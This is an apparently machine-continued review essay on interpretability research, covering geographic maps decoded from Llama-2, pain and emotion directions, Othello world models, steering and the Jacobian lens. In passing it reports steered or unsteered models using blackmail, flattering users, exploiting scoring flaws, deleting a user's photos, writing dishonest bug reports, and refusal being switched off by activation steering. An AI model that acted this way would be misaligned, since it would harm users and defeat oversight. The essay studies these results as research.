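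New York is a useful test of whether larger models have finer maps, because knowing a place's country doesn't help locate it within the city. R² rises from 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 to 0.36 for the largest, which is still low. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole boroughs, even the largest model did only slightly better than chance. They expect sufficiently large models to form detailed maps of individual cities. Barenholtz's comparison covers only the world places and the historical figures, so it doesn't show how well word vectors would do on New York.

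### Whether the model uses its map

Static vectors can serve as a baseline for decoding but not for interventions. Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons, the small computing units inside each layer. They looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some whose activity tracks the location or date of the thing named. They then had the smallest Llama-2 complete sentences saying that a song, a film or a book "was written in 19". Setting one neuron that tracks dates to different values changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

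They also switched off two space neurons, one at a time, and looked for the words in Wikipedia that became hardest to predict. For one neuron, these were mostly codes and figures in descriptions of climates. For the other, the most common was "Europe", after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". So the neurons matter for some predictions about places, but a neuron that helps to produce "Europe" may only mark a region, without recording where in Europe a city is.

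*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test for relations between objects, such as "above" and "left of". The researchers found directions in the hidden states that correspond to directions in space and added them at the last token before the answer. The model's answer changed as intended in 74.3% of cases overall and in all 100 cases for "above". This shows that the output depends on these directions, but because they were added just before the answer, the direction for "above" might simply promote the word "above", even if the model doesn't represent the layout of the scene.

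### Whether word statistics can amount to a map

If a decodable map is enough to count as a model of the world, then word vectors have one too, though it is crude. Some people accept this conclusion, while others find it absurd and reject the premise. Both reactions appear in the comments on jacob_drori's post. gabrielrecc expected very simple models to give a similar globe because of statistical associations between the names of nearby places. gwern replied that people have long used such results to dismiss language models, on the grounds that word2vec "obviously" has no world model, and called the disagreement "a modus ponens/tollens thing".

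Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, try to settle such disputes with a definition. A layer of a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its hidden states into a simplified description of the world. The network has *learned* this model only if no equally simple function can get the same description from the network's input. Their first example of a network that fails this condition is one that receives word co-occurrence counts as input. The counts already contain a rough linear model of geography, so the network would not have had to learn it. They mention Gurnee and Tegmark's maps when discussing this example.

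The definition clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because whether Llama-2 meets the condition depends on what counts as its input. If the input is the co-occurrence counts of all the text it trained on, much of the map was already in the input. But when a probe reads the hidden state for "Marseille", the input is a few tokens, and a map decoded from the vectors for those tokens is much worse than one decoded from the later layers. If that is the input, Llama-2 has learned a good part of its map.

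On the other side, whestler, another reader of the post, argues that a system can predict text well only by compressing it into something like a model of the reality the text describes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* gives a more exact reason to expect a map, which is that nearby places share more of their contexts in text. If this is right, associations and maps aren't rival explanations, because geography gets into text through associations. Louwerse and Zwaan's result is good evidence for this, since their method received no coordinates.

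Text statistics reflect whatever the text describes, including fictional places. A 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, mentioned by Godey and colleagues, predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings*. Some associations behind a decoded map also have little to do with distance. British spellings are associated with places farther east because most of the countries that use them lie east of the Americas, so a system that relied on them might put a Jamaican town too far east.

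Superficial statistics support a large share of the decoding, so accurate decoding does not establish Gurnee and Tegmark's conclusion that Llama-2 has learned something beyond them. Llama-2 does order places within countries better than word vectors do, but this could come from either richer associations or something closer to a map.

To tell these apart, Barenholtz suggests using places whose stated location differs from the one their names and surrounding words suggest. For example, a story might describe a town called New Bordeaux on the coast of Chile, with French street names and bakeries and a French-speaking mayor. Averaged word vectors would probably put the town near France. If a probe on the model's hidden states put it in South America, associations with the words in the story would be a much less likely explanation.

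## Emotion and pain: what word vectors reproduce and what interventions add

Two papers from 2026 decode feelings from language models rather than places and dates. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic) reports directions in the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track what a character in a story is feeling. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg) reports a direction for pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion weights. In addition to decoding, both teams shifted the hidden states along these directions and found that the models behaved differently.

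### From example sentences to a direction

Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 short sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological, social, moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (constant confusion or failure). The other five are controls and cover fear, other negative emotions, bad events in the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral events. Each sentence ends with "I feel:", and they recorded the model's hidden state at the colon.

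The direction is the average hidden state for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls. In this invented example, each hidden state has two numbers.

| Sentence | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The knife slices into my finger (pain) | (4, 3) | 10 |
| Everyone at the party ignores me (pain) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| The footsteps behind me get closer (fear) | (2, 1) | 4 |
| The train enters the station (neutral) | (0, −1) | −2 |

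The pain sentences average (2, 2) and the controls (1, 0), so the direction is (1, 2). A sentence's score is its first number plus twice its second.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the usual measure of how well such scores separate two groups. If each pain sentence is paired with each control, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the pain sentence scores higher. Here it is 0.75, because the pain sentence scores higher in every pair except one, where the party sentence scores below the footsteps control. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

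A difference between two averages can also pick up features unrelated to pain. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore removed from the direction the main patterns of variation among the control sentences, enough to explain half of their variance. On held-out sentences, the resulting direction had an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the model. Results were similar for small and large models, and for models with and without instruction tuning.

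Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar method, as Barenholtz describes. Claude wrote stories on 100 topics about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. The direction for an emotion is the average hidden state over its stories minus the average over the stories for the other emotions, again with the main patterns from neutral text removed.

### The same directions from word vectors

Barenholtz applied the pain study's method to three sets of static embeddings, representing each sentence by the average of its word vectors. The table gives the AUC for sentences left out of the fitting. The keyword counts come from an independent review of the pain study.

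| Sentences | Keyword counts | Static embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural wording | 0.73 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Fixed template | 0.67 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |

Averaged word vectors close about half the gap between keyword counts and the language models, so the reviewers were premature in concluding from the keyword counts that vocabulary did not explain the separation.

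Language models are clearly better than static word vectors at telling pain from intense positive experiences, which are not among the five kinds of control. The direction built from static word vectors separates the two with an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71, while Tagliabue and colleagues report that the direction in every language model separates them. The word-vector direction may therefore partly measure how intense a sentence is.

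The direction also seemed specific to pain because its average cosines with the directions for fear and negative emotion were only 0.12 and 0.21. However, the method subtracts an average that includes fearful and angry sentences, which pushes the result away from those emotions. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured every direction from the same neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. They conclude that pain shares a large component with other unpleasant states and has a smaller one of its own. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static embeddings, so we can learn little from it about what language models add.

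Anthropic has not released the original emotion stories, so Barenholtz used stories from an independent replication. A small Qwen model had written these about 12 emotions, following the original instruction never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. They identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% for guessing.

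The ban, which was meant to show that the directions capture emotions and not just emotion words, removes one word but leaves the vocabulary that usually surrounds it. In the original paper's example for "desperate", a man is facing arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. Writers often use "desperate" when they describe such troubles, so the word vectors for the rest of the story still point towards it. Barenholtz also built directions from only the vectors for the twelve emotion words. These reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 on the stories, even though the stories don't contain those words.

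The result also holds for text that wasn't written to avoid certain words. In a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. About a quarter of the comments contained an emotion word or a synonym, and removing them lowered the AUC by only 0.01.

Nobody has scored Claude and the word vectors on the same stories, so these results don't show how much better Claude does. Barenholtz thinks a better test of the model is a set of scenarios in the Anthropic paper in which one quantity changes but the wording hardly does. For example, as a character's dose of medicine rises from harmless to fatal across versions of a scenario, the average of the word vectors stays almost the same, so a direction that tracks the danger must depend on more than that average.

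### Whose pain the direction tracks

In the latest version of their paper, from October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own comparison with word vectors. They wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, rejects or threatens the model, and in others the user is grieving or injured. They scored each conversation along the pain direction just before the model replies, in standard deviations from the model's average.

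On the pain direction, harm aimed at the model scored 0.43 on average and the user's suffering scored −0.60, a gap of 1.03. Conversations about a user's physical pain, such as a broken arm, scored lowest, below casual chat. The directions for fear and negative emotion were higher when the user was suffering than when harm was aimed at the model. In four sets of static embeddings, the gap for pain ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

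Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that "statistical correlations between words alone" cannot account for the gap. Averaged word vectors cannot account for it, because they are nearly the same for "You're an idiot" and "I'm an idiot". In the language models, redirecting insults in this way removed about half of the score's rise above neutral conversations. The models therefore combine words in context, but the result could still reflect only what usually follows what in text. People who have just been insulted often write a hurt reply, while people who have just heard about a broken arm write a kind one.

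Further tests by Tagliabue and colleagues fit this explanation. When they swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke every line and the user was about to reply, the gap was nearly as large (0.98, compared with 1.07 for the same conversations unswapped). It also persisted when they introduced the next speaker as Marie Curie or a talking teapot. It shrank to about a fifth of its size when the conversation became a line of dialogue in a book the user was writing. They say the direction may track the state of whoever speaks next, which need not be a state of the model. They consider these tests exploratory, partly because a one-line introduction may not make a model take on a character.

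### Editing a game board

An intervention can show more than decoding because it tests a prediction about behaviour. A clear example comes from the board game Othello, in which a player must place each disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as "E3", with no board or rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

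A nonlinear probe could read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the hidden states with an error rate as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered the hidden states until the probe's output matched a different board, such as one with a single square changed from white to black. They then compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. The model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it.

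The edits worked even better, with 0.06 errors, on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. The training games contain no examples of what follows such a board, so a record of which moves tend to go together could hardly supply the answers.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler description of the same board. A linear probe for black and white discs is right only about 75% of the time. But because the players alternate, the model only has to represent whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" is up to 99.6% accurate. Adding the probe's "mine" direction to the hidden states, for example, changes an opponent's disc to the current player's in the model's representation, and the predicted moves change accordingly, with 0.10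 errors on average.

However, the model does not always work out the board first. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then there are fewer empty squares and more of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board still changed the moves in late games, with only 0.11 errors. An edit can therefore succeed even where the model may normally find some moves without first working out the board.

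### Steering towards pain

The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should follow from an edit. Controls matter more when a researcher adds an emotion to a model's hidden states, because no rules determine what the model should do.

According to summaries by Barenholtz and by Khan, Ather and colleagues (*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, 2026), Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion directions influence Claude's behaviour, including its preferences and how often it uses blackmail, flatters users or exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments because Claude's weights are not public, but the pain experiments used open models.

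Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model writes. In the invented example, adding (1, 2) once to the hidden state for the train gives (1, 1) and raises the train's score from −2 to 3, above the party's. Tagliabue and colleagues did this at one layer with 50 neutral prompts, such as "I put the receipts in the drawer. I feel:". They had measured the direction at a later layer, but the added vector was too short compared with the hidden state there to have any effect, so they steered at an earlier one.

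In all 25 models, the output changed in similar stages as the dose increased. A small dose produced vague distress, such as feeling trapped in the drawer. Larger doses produced statements of worthlessness and failure, and the largest produced repetition or nonsense. The output rarely mentioned a body.

In a second experiment, a model was told what each of two buttons did and had to press one. The buttons had arbitrary names, such as "guitar" and "piano". Tagliabue and colleagues first fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models, because the original versions mostly replied that an AI has no feelings instead of choosing. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model pressed the first button without steering and when steered with directions of equal length for pain, fear, sadness and nothing in particular.

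| Choice | None | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Agree with a false claim, or correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |

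The pain direction has a strong effect that not every disturbance of the same size produces. Tagliabue and colleagues tried 100 more random directions on the four choices in the table that involve deleting photos or weights, and at most 5 matched the pain direction on any one choice. Steering also left the model's accuracy on factual questions unchanged. The effect is less specific to pain in the largest model (72 billion parameters), which chose deleting the photos over doing nothing 51% of the time under pain and 54% under sadness.

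It is much less clear that the steered model acts as if it were in pain. When it could choose between a button that "relieves your pain" and one that did nothing, it pressed the relief button 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. A promise of relief also did not make the harmful buttons more attractive. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked separately which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. They conclude that steering disrupts the model's avoidance of harm, and that its choices show neither a wish for relief nor a preference for harm.

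The intervention also has to be the right strength. At half that strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, the choices depended on which button the prompt listed first. The experiment covers only fine-tuned models from one family, so the percentages don't apply to the Qwen models that people use.

### Steering through vocabulary

Steering a model along a direction for an emotion can change whether it refuses requests. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens simply because steering makes some words more likely than others. From Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, they extracted one direction for how pleasant an emotion is and another for arousal, meaning how agitated it is. Raising arousal cut refusals from 87% to 5% on a set of harmful requests. Lowering it raised refusals from 20% to 86%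 on a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Nine random directions had little effect.

Sun and colleagues explain steering's effect on refusals by the words with which models usually refuse or comply. "Sorry" and "can't" differ in arousal from "sure" and "here", so steering changes how likely the model is to begin with each. A reply that begins with "sure" will presumably tend to go on to comply. If so, the direction controls refusals without putting the model in an agitated, reckless mood.

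In an extreme case from *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model along a line from anger to joy shifted the tone of its writing as intended, according to three raters who didn't know the direction of steering. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. Steering toward anger evidently made angry words more likely, whether or not it also produced anything like an angry state.

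Vocabulary can explain some of the pain results but probably not all of them. The steered models' complaints are full of the kind of words that the pain direction promotes, such as "worthless". However, a second version of the direction, built from the template sentences, promotes physical words such as "burning" and "excruciating", and steering with it still mostly produced complaints of worthlessness. In the button task, the model answered with an emotionally neutral word such as "guitar", but the direction could still have drawn it to whichever description sounded most distressing. That would explain why it named the harmful button as both better and worse. Yet the model chose the button that "relieves your pain" less often under steering. If the direction simply favored descriptions with matching words, the model should have chosen that button more often, because its description contains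 the word "pain".

### What the model does without steering

Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour when researchers add it strongly enough. The claim that the direction drives behaviour also requires an effect without steering, and for pain the evidence of one is weak. Tagliabue and colleagues offered the photo-deleting button in 140 conversations in which a user insulted or manipulated the model. The pain direction is active in such conversations, but without steering the model never pressed the button in 560 choices. The paper's subtitle, *LLMs Represent Self-Directed Harm and Act on It*, is therefore hard to justify, since the models acted only when the researchers added the direction.

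Ablation, the reverse of steering, removes a direction from the hidden state. In the invented example, the hidden state for the train scores −2 along the direction (1, 2). Ablation adds 0.4 times the direction, which changes the hidden state to (0.4, −0.2) and the score to 0. When Tagliabue and colleagues removed the pain directions, 24 of the 25 models responded to hostile users much as before. The exception, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, sometimes began to treat the hostility as a joke. They point out that the models hadn't shown any distress before ablation, so there was little for it to remove.

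Khan and colleagues ran a more informative ablation test because they chose a task that the models normally perform, classifying tweets as positive or negative. They extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models, using Reddit comments labelled by emotion. A probe given only a tweet's scores along these directions was right 89% to 91% of the time. They then removed the directions and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random directions, scaled so that both changed the hidden states by the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 more in the larger. On film reviews, the extra loss was under one point and could have been chance. The models' hidden states therefore contain plenty of emotional information that a probe can use, but their own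 classifications hardly depend on these particular directions.

Other work finds the same gap for different kinds of information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzed a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B whether a statement is true. Switching off features that matter to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that matter only to the probe and 1% for random features. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe for how expert a conversation partner is works best at layer 8, but changing that information has no effect on the model's output until around layer 36.

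### Readable before it has an effect

The gap can also appear during training. The Pythia models are useful for studying this because their developers published many intermediate versions. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared eight stages of training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The tasks were simple questions with known answers. Xun measured how well a probe could read the answer from the hidden states, how well the model's output scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and whether adding the probe's direction to the hidden states changed those scores.

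The probe's AUC was at least 0.99 in every model by step 1,000. The output's AUC rose much more slowly. In the largest model, it went from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last stage. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the output away from the right answer. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it helped significantly, but the effect was gone by step 16,000.

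*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a similar order for grammar in two Pythia models, whose hidden states encode whether a subject is singular or plural before the models' output reflects it.

Xun's steering results are harder to generalize than the probe results. Xun added one direction at one place in the network, and acknowledges that other kinds of intervention might work. A repetition with two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, showed the same pattern more weakly.

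Stronger edits do work early in training, at least on another task. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models lists that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting words and a question about one of the names. When a model answered wrongly, they pushed its hidden state from the wrong answer towards the right one, by half the hidden state's length. The table shows how many of these errors the push corrected in the 1.4-billion-weight model. The "probe's answer" column shows the result of pushing towards whatever answer the probe had read, right or wrong.

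| Training step | Errors | Right answer | Probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, the hidden states could already control the output. In a separate batch of errors from that stage, the probe read the right answer only 23% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six tasks. For this task, effective steering seems to have come before reliable reading. Xun's order therefore does not always hold in training, but both studies show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well steering works.

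Ravulapalli and Chadha also warn that a probe finding the right answer when the model gets it wrong does not show that the model ignores the information. Suppose a model chooses whichever of A and B has the higher score. A always scores 0, while B scores −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model always answers A, so it is wrong whenever B is correct, though a probe on its hidden states may be right every time. But B's score also depends on which answer is correct, so the information has reached the output. Adding 1.5 to B's score in every case would make all the model's answers correct.

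### What the researchers claim about experience

Sofroniew and colleagues call the states they describe "functional emotions". Barenholtz notes that they use the term without implying that Claude feels anything. Khan and colleagues likewise say that their emotion directions concern labelled emotional content, not subjective experience.

Tagliabue and colleagues define pain by what it does, as a typically aversive state that leads to avoidance and disrupts normal behaviour. They avoid the word "suffering" because it suggests conscious experience. They say they have not shown that the pain direction is consciously experienced, and that it isn't clear whether language models can be conscious. Steering might make a model play a character in pain, or activate a concept of its own pain, without putting it in pain. The researchers still think the results could matter for the welfare of AI systems,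 and as a precaution they tried to use the weakest steering that had a measurable effect.

They also suggest that the failure to seek relief could resemble the passivity of animals that have learned they cannot escape a shock. This is possible, but they had designed the button task to look for relief-seeking as a sign of pain. If not seeking relief also counts as a sign of pain, the task can't provide much evidence either way.

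Barenholtz's results show that decoding such states from a model is weak evidence that they exist, but they don't show that models lack them. Asking the models doesn't settle the question either. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied having feelings in all eight replies to questions about its state before fine-tuning, and in none after training on 1,684 examples chosen to remove such denials.

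## Translating activations into words

Researchers can use newer tools to turn a language model's hidden states directly into words, rather than asking the model about itself. If such a tool produces the word "spider", the model may be using the concept of a spider at that point. But the word could also repeat something in the prompt or, if a second language model wrote the description, reflect what that model associates with the topic.

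### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, introduce the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens lists the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text, without using a second model. The team worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and built the lens for each layer in four steps.

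1. *Nudging.* A small change to a hidden state passes through the remaining layers and changes the final hidden states, at the same token and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian matrix records how fast each number in a final hidden state changes with each number in the earlier one. The researchers calculate these rates with calculus instead of making the nudges one by one.
2. *Averaging.* They average the tables over token positions and 1,000 texts, which gives a single matrix J for the layer.
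3. *Translating.* Multiplying a hidden state *h* by J approximates what *h* contributes, on average, to the final hidden states.
4. *Reading off.* They rescale the result and multiply it by the vocabulary matrix W, which contains one vector per token and which the model itself uses to score possible next tokens. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

In short, the scores are W · norm(J *h*), where "norm" is the rescaling.

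Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. On average, raising the first by 0.01 changes the two final numbers by 0 and 0.01, and raising the second by 0.01 changes them by 0.03 and 0.01. A hidden state of (1, 2) then becomes 1 × (0, 1) + 2 × (3, 1) = (6, 3). If the vocabulary vector is (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight", "spider" scores 6 and "eight" scores 3. An older tool, the logit lens, skips this translation and applies the vocabulary vectors directly to (1, 2), which would rank "eight" first. The two tools give similar results in the last few layers, but the logit lens works less well in earlier ones.

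Averaging across texts separates a concept from its use in any one text. In a question about legs, strengthening the concept "spider" may make the word "eight" more likely. In most other texts it won't, but it will still make the word "spider" more likely at some point, so the link between the concept and the word "spider" remains after averaging.

The readouts often resemble answers in an association task. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list, the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared among the top 25 tokens within the first few items, including words Claude had not read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared at a time. A word in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is considering that particular word. Gurnee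 and colleagues think the many animal names in the readout for a list of animals together represent the category.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the hidden states, and about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. The part of a hidden state that a few of these directions can reproduce is called its J-space component, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next token.

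### Report, control and reasoning

In the simplest test, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's readout just before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" component of the hidden states with an equal amount of "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". This is unsurprising, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words.

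The tests of reasoning are more informative. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, but it appears in the readout at intermediate layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. If the "ant" direction merely promoted the word "ant", Claude would have written "ant". Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

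The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the model would not need to reason from the animal to the number. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

A single swap can also affect answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the intended answer came first in only 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

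Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. They represented each concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts about the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split the result into its J-space component and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each. A swap succeeded in the naming test if the new item was among Claude's five most likely answers, and in the two-step questions if the new answer was the most likely one.

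| Test | J-space share of variance | Success, J-space component | Success, remainder | Success, remainder with J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from a category | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

For the swaps in the last column, the researchers kept the concept's J-space values from the original run. Swapping the remainder then had almost no effect, so most of the remainder's influence must come from later layers copying the concept into the J-space. This is good evidence that the model uses the J-space, at least on these two tasks.

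In a test of control over its internal representations, Claude had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in several layers. When Claude was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared. But mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so "orange" may have appeared mainly because the prompt mentioned citrus. The arithmetic result is harder to explain by word association.

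Claude is less able to suppress a concept. When the researchers told it not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept still appeared in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and the word "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the model before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers tentatively suggest that Claude notices its failure, but acknowledge that the instruction itself might bring up these words.

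Most of these tests alter hidden states directly, but one training experiment comes closer to ordinary behaviour. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reports about software bugs that an agent had invented. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its readouts. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. Training Haiku on its reflections evidently changed its behaviour even when it wasn't asked to reflect.

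### Processing that stays out of words

Claude also does much of its work without the J-space. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it noticed a French sentence the researchers had inserted. The results were similar for eight passages.

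Some information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. Claude can break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appear in the readout while it does so. When asked how many characters a line had, Claude answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where Claude broke its lines.

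The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words that Claude was about to say. Claude could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. Its score on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed directions from the widest range of layers. It also became worse at translating and summarising.

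These results resemble what global workspace theory describes, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the Anthropic team revised its paper partly in response to their questions. The team takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Removing the active word directions made Claude describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. Claude's vivid language therefore depends on the J-space both when it describes itself and when it describes someone else.

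### What association answers can sample

In an association task, a model has to put something into words. If it can verbalize only part of its processing, its answers can at best sample that part. They may reveal little about how the model keeps track of grammar or line length, for example, even if those processes also arrange words systematically.

This could help explain why Schiekiera and colleagues found only a moderate match between a model's associations and its whole hidden states. If the J-space makes up a tenth of the hidden state or less, the model's answers could reflect the J-space accurately and still correlate poorly with the whole state. Repeating the comparison with only the J-space component would test this explanation, since the correlations should be higher if it is right.

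This is still speculative because Gurnee and colleagues did not use an association task, and their Claude models may differ from the small open models that Schiekiera and colleagues studied. The Anthropic team also acknowledges that single-token directions probably don't fully capture the J-space.

The character count suggests another limit, which is that the wording of an association task may affect what it samples. A question can bring information into the J-space that would otherwise stay outside it. This may be why models matched people better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked for ratings than when they asked for free lists of properties.

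### Descriptions in whole sentences

The Jacobian lens produces only single tokens, so a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. The readouts are still useful for finding parts of a model that affect its behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them with sample texts and automatic descriptions to choose neurons for steering open models. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods, though the experiment doesn't separate the lens's contribution from that of the sample texts and descriptions.

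A verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's hidden states, can write whole sentences. It is hard to train because nobody knows the correct description of a hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, solve this problem by adding a second model, the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a hidden state *h* in place of one token's input vector and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and has to produce the original numbers. Training minimises the average of

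‖*h* − reconstruction‖²,

the squared distance between the hidden state and the reconstruction.

Both models started as copies of the model under study, except that the reconstructor kept only the layers up to the one that *h* comes from. At first, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received a hidden state as input, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each hidden state. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for texts that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to reconstruct hidden states more accurately from those texts.

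The score for the reconstructions works like R² for a probe. The summaries alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nothing in the objective requires the descriptions to be readable or true. The initial summaries keep them readable, along with a penalty for drifting too far from the summaries' style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to see whether they were informative. As training progressed, the descriptions revealed more of the facts that a reader could infer from the text, such as a user's gender or occupation.

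The researchers also checked individual descriptions by other methods. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to the probable cause, which was training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

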